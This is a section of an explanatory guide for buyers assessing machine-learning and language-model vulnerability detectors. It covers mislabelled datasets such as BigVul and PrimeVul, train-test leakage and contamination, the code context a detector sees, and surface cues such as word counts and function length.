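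A detector that flags all 19 mislabelled functions and 62 of the 81 vulnerable ones scores 81%, the same as a perfect detector, even though it misses almost a quarter of the real vulnerabilities.

Zhang and Chen's results suggest that real detectors do learn this habit. They rescored five detectors, all trained on the original labels, against corrected ones. F1 fell for all five, by 0.04 to 0.27 on BigVul and by 0.05 to 0.09 on DiverseVul. It fell most for CodeT5, a language model for code, from 0.88 to 0.61 on BigVul. CodeT5's recall stayed at 83%, but its precision dropped from 94% to 48%. The published figures imply that about three quarters of its false alarms under the corrected labels were on functions whose labels the agent had overturned.

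Some of the drop has other causes, because the corrected test also leaves out undecided cases and duplicates. CodeT5's F1 was 0.82 when the overturned functions were removed altogether, so about 0.07 of the drop came from other changes to the test and the remaining 0.21 from counting the overturned functions as sound. Croft and colleagues had found the same pattern on their much smaller hand-checked samples, where precision fell by 29% to 80% and recall did not change significantly.

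Scores can also drop sharply when a detector moves to a more carefully checked test. Li, Bui and colleagues built such a test, BenchVul, in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (2025). People checked every example, and 92% of a reviewed set met all the criteria. A model trained on BigVul scored 0.776 on BigVul's own test and 0.519 on BenchVul, which is close to guessing. Wrong labels are one possible reason for the drop. Another is that BenchVul's code may look unlike anything in BigVul, because language models wrote 82% of it, according to Ouchebara and Dupont.

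Training on corrected labels has mixed effects. Retraining CodeT5 on them raised its F1 on the corrected BigVul test from 0.61 to 0.70, but also raised its miss rate from 17% to 30%. A company that wanted to block vulnerable code before it is merged, and could tolerate more false alarms, might reasonably prefer the model trained on the uncorrected labels. These results come from single training runs, so small differences between models mean little.

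### PrimeVul's stricter rules

Ding and colleagues tried to get better labels without reading every function. They pooled the security commits from four earlier datasets, including BigVul and DiverseVul, and labelled a function vulnerable only if it met one of two criteria.

Ding and colleagues labelled a function vulnerable only if it met one of two rules. Under OneFunc, the function must be the only one that the commit changed. NVDCheck relies on the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's annotated catalogue of CVEs. The catalogue's description must name either the function or its file. If it names only the file, the function must be the only one that the commit changed in that file. They dropped any commit in which no function met either rule.

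They then checked 50 functions labeled by each rule by hand, with three people voting, and found 86% of the OneFunc labels and 92% of the NVDCheck labels correct. With a sample of only 50, the true figure for NVDCheck could plausibly be anywhere from about 81% to 97%. Zhang and Chen's much larger audit supports the higher end.

Label errors affect how to interpret the miss rates of about 90% on PrimeVul. If 8% to 14% of the "vulnerable" labels are wrong, a perfect detector would appear to miss that share of the functions labeled vulnerable. Hidden flaws in functions labeled sound could raise that figure, but the wrong "vulnerable" labels can't explain most of the misses.

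The rules also narrow the test. The zstd commit changed four functions, so it fails OneFunc, and it would qualify under NVDCheck only if the catalogue's description pointed to the faulty function. PrimeVul is therefore skewed towards small repairs and well-described flaws, and a detector's recall on it may not hold for vulnerabilities that need larger repairs.

VulSpot keeps more of the doubtful labels and gives each label a confidence level, using rules much like PrimeVul's. In its C and C++ part, 81% of the "vulnerable" labels have the highest confidence level. Ouchebara and Dupont have not yet audited how accurate the labels at each level are.

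Both approaches depend on good CVE records, which may become harder to find. In April 2026 NIST, the US standards agency that runs the catalogue, announced that it would no longer add details to every CVE, after submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025.

### What to ask about the labels

A vendor who quotes a recall figure should be able to explain who or what labelled the test and what "vulnerable" means there. It could mean that a security commit changed the function, that the function has a real defect, or that an attacker can exploit that defect. If the labels come from commits that fixed vulnerabilities, the buyer should ask whether every commit has a CVE and how the dataset's makers handled commits that changed several functions. A high score on BigVul or Devign with the original labels is almost no evidence that a detector works, and may even count slightly against it.

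The buyer should also ask how many of the labels someone has checked and what they found. If nobody has checked any, a small audit is practical. Risse and colleagues' two researchers each spent roughly 15 minutes per function, so 50 functions would take about 25 hours of expert time. Zhang and Chen's agent took about 20 minutes and cost less than two dollars per label, though someone would still have to set it up and review a sample of its decisions.

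Having someone read a sample of the detector's supposed errors also helps. Loose and colleagues did this with 200 apparent mistakes by a model that looks for commits that fix vulnerabilities. In the collection that included commits without CVEs, most of the model's "misses" turned out to be wrong labels. For a detector tested on BigVul or DiverseVul, the auditor can use Zhang and Chen's corrected data and ask what share of the confirmed vulnerabilities the detector flags, and what share it flags of the functions whose "vulnerable" label was overturned. If the second share is nearly as high as the first, the detector has probably learned which functions security commits touch.

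Claims about particular kinds of flaw need a separate check, because the CWE categories in these datasets are often out of date. When Li and colleagues assembled BenchVul, they found that only 71% of BigVul's categories and 43% of DiverseVul's matched the current entries in the National Vulnerability Database. A vendor that advertises 90% recall on use-after-free flaws may have measured it on a set of functions that includes many other kinds of flaw.

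## Check whether the test leaked into training

A detector can score well even on a test with perfect labels if its training data included the answers. That data may contain a copy of a test function, or later code that reveals an earlier flaw. Descriptions of a public vulnerability may also appear in a language model's pretraining data, the huge amount of public text and code used for its initial training. A buyer who has the training set can search it for copies and later code. Outsiders can't search the pretraining data of most commercial models, so they have to rely on indirect evidence of leaks.

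### Copies on both sides of the split

Researchers usually split a dataset at random, training the detector on about 80% of it and testing on part of the rest. Because programmers copy so much code, a random split often puts near-identical functions in both the training and test sets. Suppose `save_name` is in the training set and the test set contains another project's copy, renamed `store_name`. A model that has memorized the label for `save_name` can then label `store_name` correctly without detecting that nothing limits `len`.

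Croft and colleagues searched four datasets for functions that closely resembled another function with the same label. One dataset, Juliet, is a collection of artificial test programs, and the other three contain real code. The researchers then tested the LineVul classifier with and without the test functions that had a copy in the training data.

| Dataset | Functions with a close copy | Recall with copies | Recall without copies |
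|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Devign | 10% | 42.8% | 39.9% |
| BigVul | 17% | 76.5% | 76.2% |
| Juliet | 84% | 94.5% | 79.9% |
| D2A | 98% | 63.0% | 4.9% |

LineVul's recall on D2A came almost entirely from memorization. D2A contained an average of 57 copies of each distinct function, partly because two of its projects, Libav and FFmpeg, share their origins. On BigVul, removing the copies made no real difference to the score, so a high rate of copying doesn't prove that a score is inflated.

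Counting only exact copies, Ding and colleagues found that 12.7% of the vulnerable functions in BigVul's test set also appeared in its training set. The figure was 18.9% for CVEfixes, another dataset built from CVE records. Some copies in BigVul have opposite labels in the two sets, so a model that memorizes the training label gets the test answer wrong.

The clearest case of inflated accuracy comes from a related task, vulnerability repair. Yadav and Wilson (2025), in *R+R*, re-examined VulRepair, a model with a reported accuracy of 44%. Its dataset merged BigVul and CVEfixes, which share many functions, and about half of the distinct test examples were also in the training set. Accuracy fell to 13% when they removed the shared examples from the test set, and to 9% when they removed them from the training set instead. They had become suspicious because some of the model's repairs required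 information found only in the repaired code.

A script can easily find exact copies by stripping spaces, tabs and line breaks from each function, computing a short fingerprint called a hash, and looking for matches. DiverseVul skipped the stripping, and 3.3% of its vulnerable test functions still had copies in training. Renaming one variable also changes the hash, so a second pass has to measure how many names and symbols two functions share. That pass will match `save_name` with its repaired version, and both should stay in the dataset, on the same side of the split.

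The search should also cover any other datasets the vendor used. Li and colleagues, who built the BenchVul test, found that 69.8% of PrimeVul's vulnerabilities also appear in DiverseVul. A vendor who trains a detector on DiverseVul and advertises its score on PrimeVul may have tested it mostly on vulnerabilities from its training data.

### Training on later code

A random split ignores dates as well. It can put the repaired `save_name` in the training set and the older, vulnerable version in the test set, so the model has already trained on the length check that the older version lacks. Ding and colleagues also found commits that fixed the same mistake in several functions at once, with some of those functions in the training set and others in the test set. In daily use, a detector has to find flaws that nobody has repaired yet, so it can't have trained on the repairs.

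The remedy is to train on older code and test on newer code. It's less clear how much this lowers scores. In *JavaVulBench*, Szolnoki and Antal (2026) split about 30,600 Java functions in several ways and trained four small models on each split. The table gives the models' F1 scores.

| Model | Random split | Unseen projects | Later flaws | Unseen kinds of flaw |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| UniXcoder | 0.446 | 0.298 | 0.171 | 0.345 |
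| GraphCodeBERT | 0.343 | 0.256 | 0.097 | 0.159 |
| CodeBERT | 0.422 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.118 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 0.341 | 0.062 | 0.335 | – |

Three of the models did far worse on later flaws, while DeepSeek-Coder hardly changed. The test sets differ in size and content, so leakage may not explain all of the gaps. *It Only Gets Worse* (2025) also found that trained detectors were much less accurate on newly disclosed vulnerabilities, but it tested only 20 such vulnerabilities. Croft and colleagues, by contrast, trained on the oldest 40% of each dataset, tested on five successively later slices, and saw no significant decline as the gap in time grew. This suggests that detectors' performance doesn't decline quickly over time, but it doesn't measure how much a random split had inflated the score.

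CodeBERT got zeros on unseen projects because it gave no vulnerable function a probability above 0.5, the usual cutoff for flagging one. It still ranked the functions in those projects about as well as UniXcoder did, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.347 against 0.346.

In the master's thesis *It turns out that ML-based Vulnerability Detection is not solved at all*, Norton (2026) ran seven models on twelve datasets and found that the most important factor was how the evaluator set the cutoff, the score above which a model flags code as vulnerable. Choosing the cutoff on a separate validation set, instead of leaving it at 0.5, raised F1 in 96.7% of experiments. The average gain was 0.148 for models trained in the standard way, more than researchers typically claim for a better model design. A buyer should therefore ask how the vendor chose the cutoff, because choosing it from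 the test results is another form of test leakage.

### Why one model scored 68% and then 3%

Ding and colleagues designed PrimeVul to keep both copies of test functions and later code out of the training data. They pooled the security commits from the four older datasets, stripped the formatting from the changed functions, hashed each function before and after its commit, and dropped it if the two hashes matched. Then they removed duplicates from the whole pool, applied their stricter labelling rules and removed duplicates again. They sorted the commits by date and used the oldest 80% for training, the next 10% for validation and the newest 10% for the test, keeping functions from the same commit together.

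Scores collapsed. The table shows the results for StarCoder2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

| Trained on | Tested on | F1 | Miss rate at the 0.5% false-positive limit |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| BigVul | BigVul | 68.26% | 69.14% |
| BigVul | PrimeVul | 3.09% | 96.83% |
| PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 18.05% | 89.64% |

People usually quote the drop from 68% to 3%, but 68% to 18% is the fairer comparison because the model trained on the matching dataset each time. Exact copies can explain only a small part of that 50-point drop. StarCoder2's accuracy and F1 on BigVul imply that it found about 71% of the vulnerable functions and wrongly flagged about 2.2% of the others. Even if it found every vulnerable function that had a copy in training, and found them only because of the copies, its F1 without the copies would still have been about 60%.

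The base rate could account for slightly more. About 6% of BigVul's functions are labelled vulnerable, compared with 2.7% of PrimeVul's test set. At PrimeVul's base rate, a detector with the same recall and false positive rate would have an F1 of about 56%. Copies and the base rate together would lower the F1 to just under 50%, which leaves about 30 points unexplained. The miss rate at a fixed false-positive limit also rose sharply, and it doesn't depend on the base rate.

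Wrong labels probably explain the largest part of the remainder. When Zhang and Chen corrected BigVul's labels and cleaned up its test, another model's F1 fell by 27 points. Near copies, functions from the same commit split between training and test, and harder code could also have contributed. Running PrimeVul with a random split would help separate these causes, but Ding and colleagues don't report doing this.

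The further drop from 18% to 3% shows that little of what StarCoder2 learned from BigVul carried over to PrimeVul. After training on BigVul, it found only about 12 of PrimeVul's 695 vulnerable test functions, compared with about 85 after training on PrimeVul. Even with a better cutoff, it would have found only 22 within the limit of 126 false alarms.

### Testing on a separately built benchmark

A detector can also learn patterns that work only on its own dataset, and searching for copies won't reveal this. To check for it, Li and colleagues trained models on several datasets and tested them all on BenchVul. The table shows UniXcoder's accuracy on each dataset's own test and on BenchVul's 230 pairs of C and C++ functions, where guessing would score 0.5. TitanVul is a training set they built by pooling seven public datasets and using language models to filter out doubtful examples.

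| Training data | Own test | BenchVul (C and C++) |
|---|---:|---:|
| BigVul | 0.776 | 0.552 |
| CVEfixes | 0.713 | 0.621 |
| VulnPatchPairs | 0.595 | 0.517 |
| DiverseVul | 0.588 | 0.697 |
| TitanVul | 0.584 | 0.730 |
| PrimeVul | 0.549 | 0.706 |

The detector trained on BigVul had the best score on its own dataset's test but was among the worst on BenchVul, where it flagged about 93% of the C and C++ functions, vulnerable or not. The detector trained on PrimeVul ranked last on its own test and second on BenchVul. A buyer who compared these detectors by their own test scores would have picked the one trained on BigVul.

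BenchVul isn't entirely independent either. Adding artificial examples to TitanVul raised accuracy on the full BenchVul test from 0.767 to 0.874, but the same system of language models wrote those examples and much of BenchVul. Li and colleagues made sure that no example appeared in both the training data and the test, but the detector may still have learned to recognise how that system writes vulnerable code.

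### Vulnerabilities that a language model has read about

A public vulnerability is often described in many advisories, discussions and commits, and a language model may have been trained on all of them. Researchers call this contamination. They usually check for it by comparing the model's scores on flaws published before and after its training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. A much lower score on the later flaws suggests that the model was relying on memory.

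Comparisons of accuracy on older and newer flaws have so far found little sign of leakage in single-function detection. *Calibration Without Comprehension* (Zibaeirad and Vieira, 2026) tested eight language models on code from 417 Linux kernel vulnerabilities. Average accuracy was 44.3% on flaws from before 2025 and 44.7% on flaws from 2025. But even the best model scored only 52.1% overall, and guessing would score 50%, so the models had little success that memorization could explain.

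They also trained three models further on public datasets that included some of the same CVEs, and found no consistent advantage on those CVEs. One reason is that a CVE number can cover several functions. In all eight LineVul cases they checked, the training set contained only safe functions from the CVE. They estimate that 84% of the overlapping examples could not have helped a model, but their counts support at most about half.

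Szolnoki and Antal compared eight language models on a sample of 200 Java functions. Six scored slightly higher when evaluated only on vulnerabilities published after the model's training cutoff. GPT-4o's F1, for example, rose from 0.488 to 0.528. This is weak evidence against memorisation, because the subsets are small and the later flaws may be easier to detect. Neither study included a model as capable as the best ones of late 2026, which may memorise more.

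Agents that work on whole projects do seem to benefit from what they have read. In *CVE-Factory*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 190 vulnerabilities to repair. Nearly all the models did worse on CVEs published after the model's release. Luo and colleagues attribute this mainly to familiarity with the project, which helped models find the right code sooner even if they didn't remember the exact repair. Qwen3-Coder made its first successful edit after an average of 6.4 steps for older CVEs and 10.3 for newer ones. These were repair tasks, but a detector also has to find its way around a project. A company should therefore expect a detector to do worse on its private code than tests on famous open-source projects suggest.

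General coding benchmarks have had the same problem. SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects, was for some time a standard measure of progress. OpenAI published the benchmark but withdrew its support in February 2026 in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), which calls it "increasingly contaminated". OpenAI examined the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these, or about one task in six overall, had tests that rejected correct solutions. Contamination and faulty tests are particularly misleading together, because a model that has seen the expected solution can pass where a correct but different answer fails.

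### How to build a clean test

A buyer can build a reasonably clean test in four steps.

1. **Filter by date.** List every language model in the tool and keep only flaws whose repair became public after the latest training cutoff. Use the date of the repair, since a commit can appear before its CVE record. This leaves few examples. *VULPO* (2025) applied such a filter for all the models it compared and ended up with 31 pairs. With 31 pairs, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 18 points either way; 400 pairs would reduce it to about 5. The filter also has to move forward whenever the vendor changes the model.

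2. **Search for copies.** Compare the test with the vendor's training data, first by hash and then by similarity. If the vendor won't share the data, search public code for each function. A new CVE may concern a function that has been public for years, in which case the model may know the code but not the flaw.

3. **Hold out whole projects.** If the vendor trained the detector on any part of a project, leave that project out of the test. Do the same for projects that grew out of it, as the overlap between FFmpeg and Libav in D2A shows.

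4. **Add private flaws.** The best test material is a company's own record of vulnerabilities that it repaired and never published. No model should have met them in pretraining, and the surrounding code is the code that the detector will have to read. Before sending them to a vendor's servers, get a written promise that the vendor won't train on them, and keep some back for the next model.

An agent can also look up answers during the test, so it should have no web access, and its copy of the project should not include the commits that fix the vulnerability.

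Szolnoki and Antal ask anyone who uses their benchmark to report the score on the whole test alongside the score on the clean part. Buyers can reasonably ask vendors for the same. If the clean score is much lower, the buyer should rely on it. If the two are close, the buyer should still check that the flaws in the clean part aren't easier to find.

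## Check whether the detector is given enough code to decide

A test with correct labels and no leaks can still leave out code the detector needs to decide, because whether a function is vulnerable often depends on the functions that call it or the functions it calls.

### A division that depends on the caller

CVE-2021-29599 is a flaw in TensorFlow, a machine learning library. One of its functions works out how to split an array into equal parts. In simplified form:

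```c
int resize_outputs(int input_size, int num_splits)
{
    if (input_size % num_splits != 0)
        return -1;
    int slice_size = input_size / num_splits;
    return resize_each(slice_size);
}
```

If `num_splits` is zero, the program divides by zero and usually crashes. The check on the first line doesn't prevent this, because it also divides by `num_splits` to find a remainder. But a reader can't tell from this function whether `num_splits` is ever zero. If every caller passes a fixed number such as 4, or rejects zero first, the function is harmless. It is a vulnerability because an attacker can craft a model that makes `num_splits` zero, according to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2021-29599 Detail*.

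Some flaws are visible in a single function. For example, a function that reads a line of any length from the network into a 32-byte buffer is faulty no matter what calls it. `save_name` is more like the TensorFlow function, because it does damage only if a caller passes a length above 32.

Other flaws depend on a callee, a function that the code calls. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) discusses CVE-2017-7875, in which a program stores a message's length in a variable that can't go above 65,535. A longer message makes the program reserve too little memory and write past the end of it. The repair uses a larger type of variable. Given only the repaired function, OpenAI's GPT-4o still reported a vulnerability. Its explanation was that the call to `erealloc`, which reserves the memory, might fail and return a null pointer (one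 that points to nothing), which the next line would use. This was sensible given the code it had, but it was a false alarm because `erealloc` stops the program when it fails. A deployed tool that cuts off its input can make the same mistake.

### Almost no function can be judged for certain on its own

Risse and colleagues found in their survey that most papers treat detection as a question about one function. They also tested whether one function contains enough code to answer it. For each of the 151 functions whose "vulnerable" labels they had confirmed, two researchers separately judged whether a reader could identify the flaw without seeing anything outside the function. The two agreed on 98% of the functions, and after discussion they concluded that a reader could not do so for any of the 151. In 73 cases the flaw depended on what another function does, and in 64 on the arguments that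 callers pass. The other 14 depended on type definitions, global values or the computer's setup.

They then took 90 functions labelled sound, tried to invent a reasonable context that would make each one vulnerable, and succeeded with 82. Across both groups, about 97% of the functions could not be judged vulnerable or sound without more context.

The result for sound functions is the weaker of the two. Many C functions crash if a caller passes a null pointer, so it is fairly easy to invent a harmful caller. A detector can also make a good guess about a function without being certain, since a function that copies data without checking its length deserves more suspicion than one that checks.

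*Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) provides some evidence that the suspicious code is often visible. Lira, Fonseca and colleagues gave four smaller language models vulnerable functions and checked a sample of the explanations by hand. With only the function to read, Claude Haiku 4.5 identified and explained the right flaw in 93.6% of cases. It may have known some of these public flaws from training. The test also included no safe functions, so it can't show whether the model would recognize one as safe, which is where missing context is likely to do the most harm.

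A buyer should therefore be suspicious of a very high score on function-level data. Risse and colleagues cite a published F1 of 0.96 on BigVul, which a detector could hardly reach by reasoning correctly about functions that lack the necessary information. Detectors may instead rely on surface patterns that correlate with the labels, since even a classifier that only counts words scores well on BigVul. Missing code may also explain some of the low scores in Cichoń and Dmitruk's paired test, but many repairs, like the one to `save_name`, add a check that is visible in the function.

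Choosing only repairs that changed a single function, as PrimeVul often does, doesn't ensure that the function alone contains enough code to reveal the vulnerability. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* gives the example of CVE-2018-5814, a PrimeVul entry from a Linux driver. The function releases a lock that its caller passes to it. Its code looks correct, but the kernel crashes when error-handling code elsewhere passes the function a null pointer.

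### More code can make a detector worse

*Beyond Function-Level Analysis* tested whether adding a function's callers and callees helps two small classifiers, CodeBERT and UniXcoder, detect vulnerabilities. Accuracy fell for both models on all three datasets. UniXcoder's accuracy on PrimeVul, for example, fell from 56.7% to 54.2%. These models accept only short inputs, so the result may not apply to current language models.

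Lira and colleagues tested newer models on 237 vulnerable functions. GPT-4.1 Mini flagged 74% when it read each function alone, and 54% when it also read the functions it calls. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged about 98% either way. The test included no functions without vulnerabilities, so GPT-4.1 Mini's drop could mean that it became worse at detecting flaws or just that it flagged fewer functions of any kind. The extra code also nearly doubled the cost.

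*ChainVul* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a null-pointer flaw that shows why it is difficult to choose how much code to give a detector. The function `nntp_fetch_headers` calls `mutt_mem_calloc` to allocate memory. `mutt_mem_calloc` stops the program if memory runs out, but returns a null pointer if the amount requested is zero. `nntp_fetch_headers` then uses the pointer without checking it. A detector needs only these two functions to find the flaw, but `nntp_fetch_headers` has 67 direct callers and callees. A detector that reads none of them can't trace the null pointer to its source, but if it reads them all, most of that code is irrelevant.

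### Choosing the code that matters

ChainVul is a benchmark of 1,000 real vulnerabilities, mostly in C and C++. For each one, it records a "root-cause chain", which consists of the relevant lines of code and the conditions that trigger the flaw. Some lines are essential, and others only connect them. In the `nntp_fetch_headers` example, the essential lines are the one that returns the null pointer and the two that use it. There are three conditions:

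1. `mutt_mem_calloc` returns a null pointer.
2. `nntp_fetch_headers` stores that pointer.
3. `nntp_fetch_headers` uses it.

The chain leaves out conditions that apply to only one route through the program, so a single chain can describe every way of triggering the flaw. A language model builds the chain from the CVE record and the fix, using a static analysis tool to retrieve more code until the explanation is complete. People who checked 100 chains found that they contained 87.8% of the essential lines on average, and that 98 had the right conditions.

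In 59.7% of the samples, the chain needed code that the repair had not changed. About 30% of the chains fitted inside one function, whereas Risse and colleagues found no vulnerability that a reader could confirm from one function. The results probably differ because ChainVul stops adding code once the name of a called function makes its behaviour clear, while Risse and colleagues wanted enough evidence to be sure.

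Sun and colleagues then tested four model setups on samples that needed extra code. Giving the models the code around the chain, instead of only the code the repair changed, raised F1 by 7.5 to 13 points and paired accuracy, the share of pairs a model gets right, by 6 to 16 points. The selected code was short, with a median of 2,200 tokens, the fragments of text that language models read. Adding whole files, or all callers and callees, used 3 to 100 times as much text and still left out more of the essential lines.

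These gains are close to a best case, because the system that selected the code already had the CVE record and the fix. A detector in use has to select code without information about what the flaw is, or whether there is one.

*Beyond Function-Level Analysis* introduces CPRVul, a system that does choose without that knowledge when tested. GPT-4.1 writes a short security summary of each caller, callee and global variable, and scores its relevance to the function under review. The system keeps the highest-scoring ones that fit. A second model, Qwen2.5-Coder, trained on written explanations of why functions are vulnerable or safe, then gives the verdict.

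CPRVul's accuracy on balanced PrimeVul pairs was 67.8%, compared with 56.7% for UniXcoder, a much smaller model that read only the function. Most of the improvement came from the training on explanations. Accuracy fell to 52.5%, close to guessing, without that training, but only to 65.4% without the step that selects context. Selected context did not help CodeBERT or UniXcoder, which give a verdict without reasoning.

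Even the full system is far too inaccurate to be a merge gate. Its precision and recall imply that it missed 32% of the vulnerable functions and flagged about 33% of the repaired ones.

The benefit also varies by type of flaw. On access-control flaws, where the permission check may be in a different function, CPRVul beat UniXcoder by 27 points in PrimeVul. It did worse on double frees, in which a program releases the same memory twice, even though Sun and colleagues list them among the flaws that depend most on context. CPRVul was less accurate than UniXcoder on double frees in one dataset, and in PrimeVul its recall was only 42%, against UniXcoder's 83%. However, each dataset had fewer than 30 double-free examples.

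### Stronger models need less help finding code

*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) tested agents on a production codebase whose vulnerabilities were not public. It mainly compared a short prompt with a detailed prompt plus a call graph, which is a map of which functions call which. Together, the detailed prompt and call graph raised the number of confirmed findings for three weaker models but not for GPT-5.5. Because this comparison changes two things at once, the table also shows results for the detailed prompt alone. The figures are averages of two runs.

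| Model | Short prompt | Detailed prompt | Detailed prompt with call graph |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.0 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 |

Only Gemma, the weakest model, found more with the call graph than with the detailed prompt alone. For GLM and Composer, the runs without the graph cost roughly three to four times as much, so those agents may simply have done more work. On a separate test of 21 known flaws, each of the four models found only one or two more with the call graph.

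Context can make a larger difference when a system would otherwise lack it. *Antaeus* (2026) describes a system that searches whole projects for logic flaws. Using Claude Opus 4.7, it detected 20 known vulnerabilities with information about the rest of the project and 11 without it. The full system also raised 1,732 false alarms.

An agent that can search a project usually finds the relevant code by itself. Sun and colleagues found that their agents had opened 95.6% of the essential lines for flaws they reported, and 87.2% even for flaws they missed.

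*VulContextBench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between reading code and using it. Seven models were given 111 commits that introduced vulnerabilities. They opened 73% to 92% of the relevant code but cited only 9% to 36% of it in their reports. A model may have used code it didn't cite, but anyone checking the report then has to find that code again.

### When a report names the wrong flaw

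A detector can correctly flag a function as vulnerable for the wrong reason. GPT-4o correctly reported a vulnerability in the vulnerable version of the CVE-2017-7875 function. But its explanation was that a different line might read past the end of a short message, and it did not mention the length variable. A developer who fixed only the reported problem would leave the real flaw in place.

Evaluators therefore need a rule for deciding whether a report matches the known flaw. Sun and colleagues describe four rules that existing benchmarks use. `nntp_fetch_headers` illustrates how they differ because it contains a second possible null-pointer flaw, which involves another variable, `nntp_data`, and shares one line with the known flaw. The table shows how each rule would treat a report that mentions only this second flaw.

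| Rule | What the report has to get right | Does the `nntp_data` report count? |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | That there is a vulnerability | Yes |
| Location | The file, function or line | Yes |
| Category | The type of flaw, such as a null-pointer error | Yes |
| Reasoning | Every step of a reference explanation | No |

The first three rules would give the detector credit for finding a flaw that it missed. The reasoning rule may instead reject a correct report if the report works backwards from where the program uses the pointer while the reference explanation works forwards.

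ChainVul's own rule requires a report to cite every essential line and meet every condition, in any order. This is more sensible but may still be too strict. Taken literally, it would reject a report that explains the flaw correctly but cites only one of the two lines that use the null pointer.

Sun and colleagues had people judge whether each of 400 reports was a match. Accepting every report as a match agreed with the human judgement for 35% to 58% of reports, depending on the model that wrote them. The researchers' own rule, applied by GPT-5.5, agreed for 66% to 78%. The four models' ranking stayed the same when people did the matching, but with errors this common, a recall figure from an automated judge could still be very inaccurate.

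The rule also affects the count of false alarms. ChainVul counts an alarm on repaired code only if the report describes the original flaw. This fairly tests whether a model noticed the repair, but a detector could report ten nonexistent flaws in the repaired function and still get credit for clearing it. Li, Xu and colleagues use a similar rule in their "lenient" mode. A merge gate would block the change for any of those reports, so a buyer needs a separate count of all false alarms.

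### What to ask about a tool's context

A buyer should find out what code the tool reads. Some tools read only the diff, the lines that a commit adds and removes. In a check of *VulContextBench*'s data, GPT-5.5 identified the vulnerability in 27.0% of samples from the diff alone, and in 75.1% when it also had the relevant code. People who knew about the flaw had chosen that code, so a real tool would probably gain less. Even so, a merge gate that reads only the diff is likely to miss many flaws that the same model could find with more code.

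The next question is how the tool selects code. It might use a fixed rule, a static analyser or the model itself, and the vendor should be able to supply a log of what the tool read for each verdict. The buyer can also test this by writing two versions of a small program, with the same `resize_outputs` function but different callers. One caller rejects zero, and the other passes on a number from a file that a stranger could supply. A tool that gives both versions the same verdict either didn't read the caller or didn't use what it read.

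The last thing to check is what the detector does when code is missing, for instance because a library's source is unavailable or the project exceeds the tool's input limit. Risse and colleagues suggest letting a detector abstain, although one that is given only single functions would have to abstain almost every time. They also suggest having it state the condition under which the code would be vulnerable, such as "vulnerable if `num_splits` can be zero", which a developer can then check. A company can test a tool's behavior by removing the source of a function like `erealloc` from a copy of the project and running the tool again. If the detector is a merge gate or the only reviewer, the company should treat any change that gets "not enough code to decide" as unreviewed.

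## Test whether the detector sees the flaw or surface cues

A detector may flag `save_name` without detecting that nothing limits `len`. It may instead flag any function that contains `memcpy`, including the repaired version. A surface cue is a feature that tends to accompany flaws but isn't the flaw, such as a common word, a function's length or a project's style. If the vulnerable functions in a test share a cue, a detector can score well by recognising only the cue.

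### What word counts, stray spaces and length can achieve

Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier only on how often each word occurs in a function. It had no information about word order, so it couldn't distinguish a length check before a copy from one after it. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop. The table compares its F1 scores with the best published ones.

| Dataset | Word counts only | Leading detector |
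|---|---:|---:|
| BigVul | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Devign | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| DiverseVul | 0.11 | 0.48 |

The Devign scores are even less impressive because about 48% of the dataset's functions are labeled "vulnerable", so flagging every function would give an F1 of about 0.65. That is higher than the score from word counts and almost as high as the leading detector's. Word counts did badly on DiverseVul, so the problem doesn't affect every dataset equally. Risse and colleagues also note that they have not proved that leading detectors rely on such cues. But a vendor who advertises a high score on BigVul should be able to show how much better its detector does than counting words.

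Formatting can also reveal the label. In *Mitigating fix reversal*, Bian, Li and colleagues (2026) found stray spaces at the ends of lines or functions in 59% of the BigVul functions that fixing commits had changed, but in only 2.3% of the others. At BigVul's base rate of about 6%, a rule that flagged every function with stray spaces would have an F1 of about 0.6. CodeBERT scored 0.63 on BigVul in Ding and colleagues' tests, but we can't tell from that score alone whether it used the spaces.

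PrimeVul has better labels, but its vulnerable functions tend to be long. In its training set, 0.27% of the shortest fifth of functions are vulnerable, compared with 9.38% of the longest fifth. Bian and colleagues ranked the test functions by length alone, and a random vulnerable function came above a random non-vulnerable one 81% of the time. CodeBERT trained on PrimeVul ranked the vulnerable function higher 84% of the time. When they compared only functions of nearly equal length, CodeBERT's figure fell to 67%.

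A detector can also rely on project style. If most of the vulnerable functions in a dataset come from one project, a model can learn that project's naming habits and flag code that resembles them. Testing on projects the model has never seen guards against this cue but not against function length, because in many projects long functions are more likely to be vulnerable.

### Changing the text but not the behaviour

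Editing a function without changing what it does can show what a detector relies on. Renaming `len` to `n` in `save_name` leaves the overflow in place, so the verdict should stay the same.

Risse and Böhme (2024), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, applied 11 such changes to the test functions of two datasets, Devign and VulDeePecker, and reran six trained detectors. On average, accuracy fell by 2.5 percentage points on Devign, and F1 fell by 0.043 on VulDeePecker. These average drops are small, but the effect varied widely between changes. Adding white space, renaming things and removing comments had little effect. Depending on the detector, reordering a function's parameters lowered accuracy on Devign by 2 to 11 points, and adding a call to an empty function lowered it by 2 to 18 points.

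Including edited functions in the training data helped when the training and test edits were the same, restoring 69% of the lost accuracy on Devign and 66% of the lost F1 on VulDeePecker. When the edits were different, the loss of accuracy was on average 30% larger than with no edited training data, and the loss of F1 was 78% larger. Training on a random mixture of edits restored some of the accuracy. A vendor's claim that a detector is "robust to renaming" is therefore weak evidence that it can cope with other harmless edits.

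These six detectors are small, older models. Current language models may be less sensitive to such edits, but a buyer can easily check this. Stable verdicts are only a minimum requirement, because a detector that flags everything will pass any test of this kind.

### The paired test and a detector that guesses

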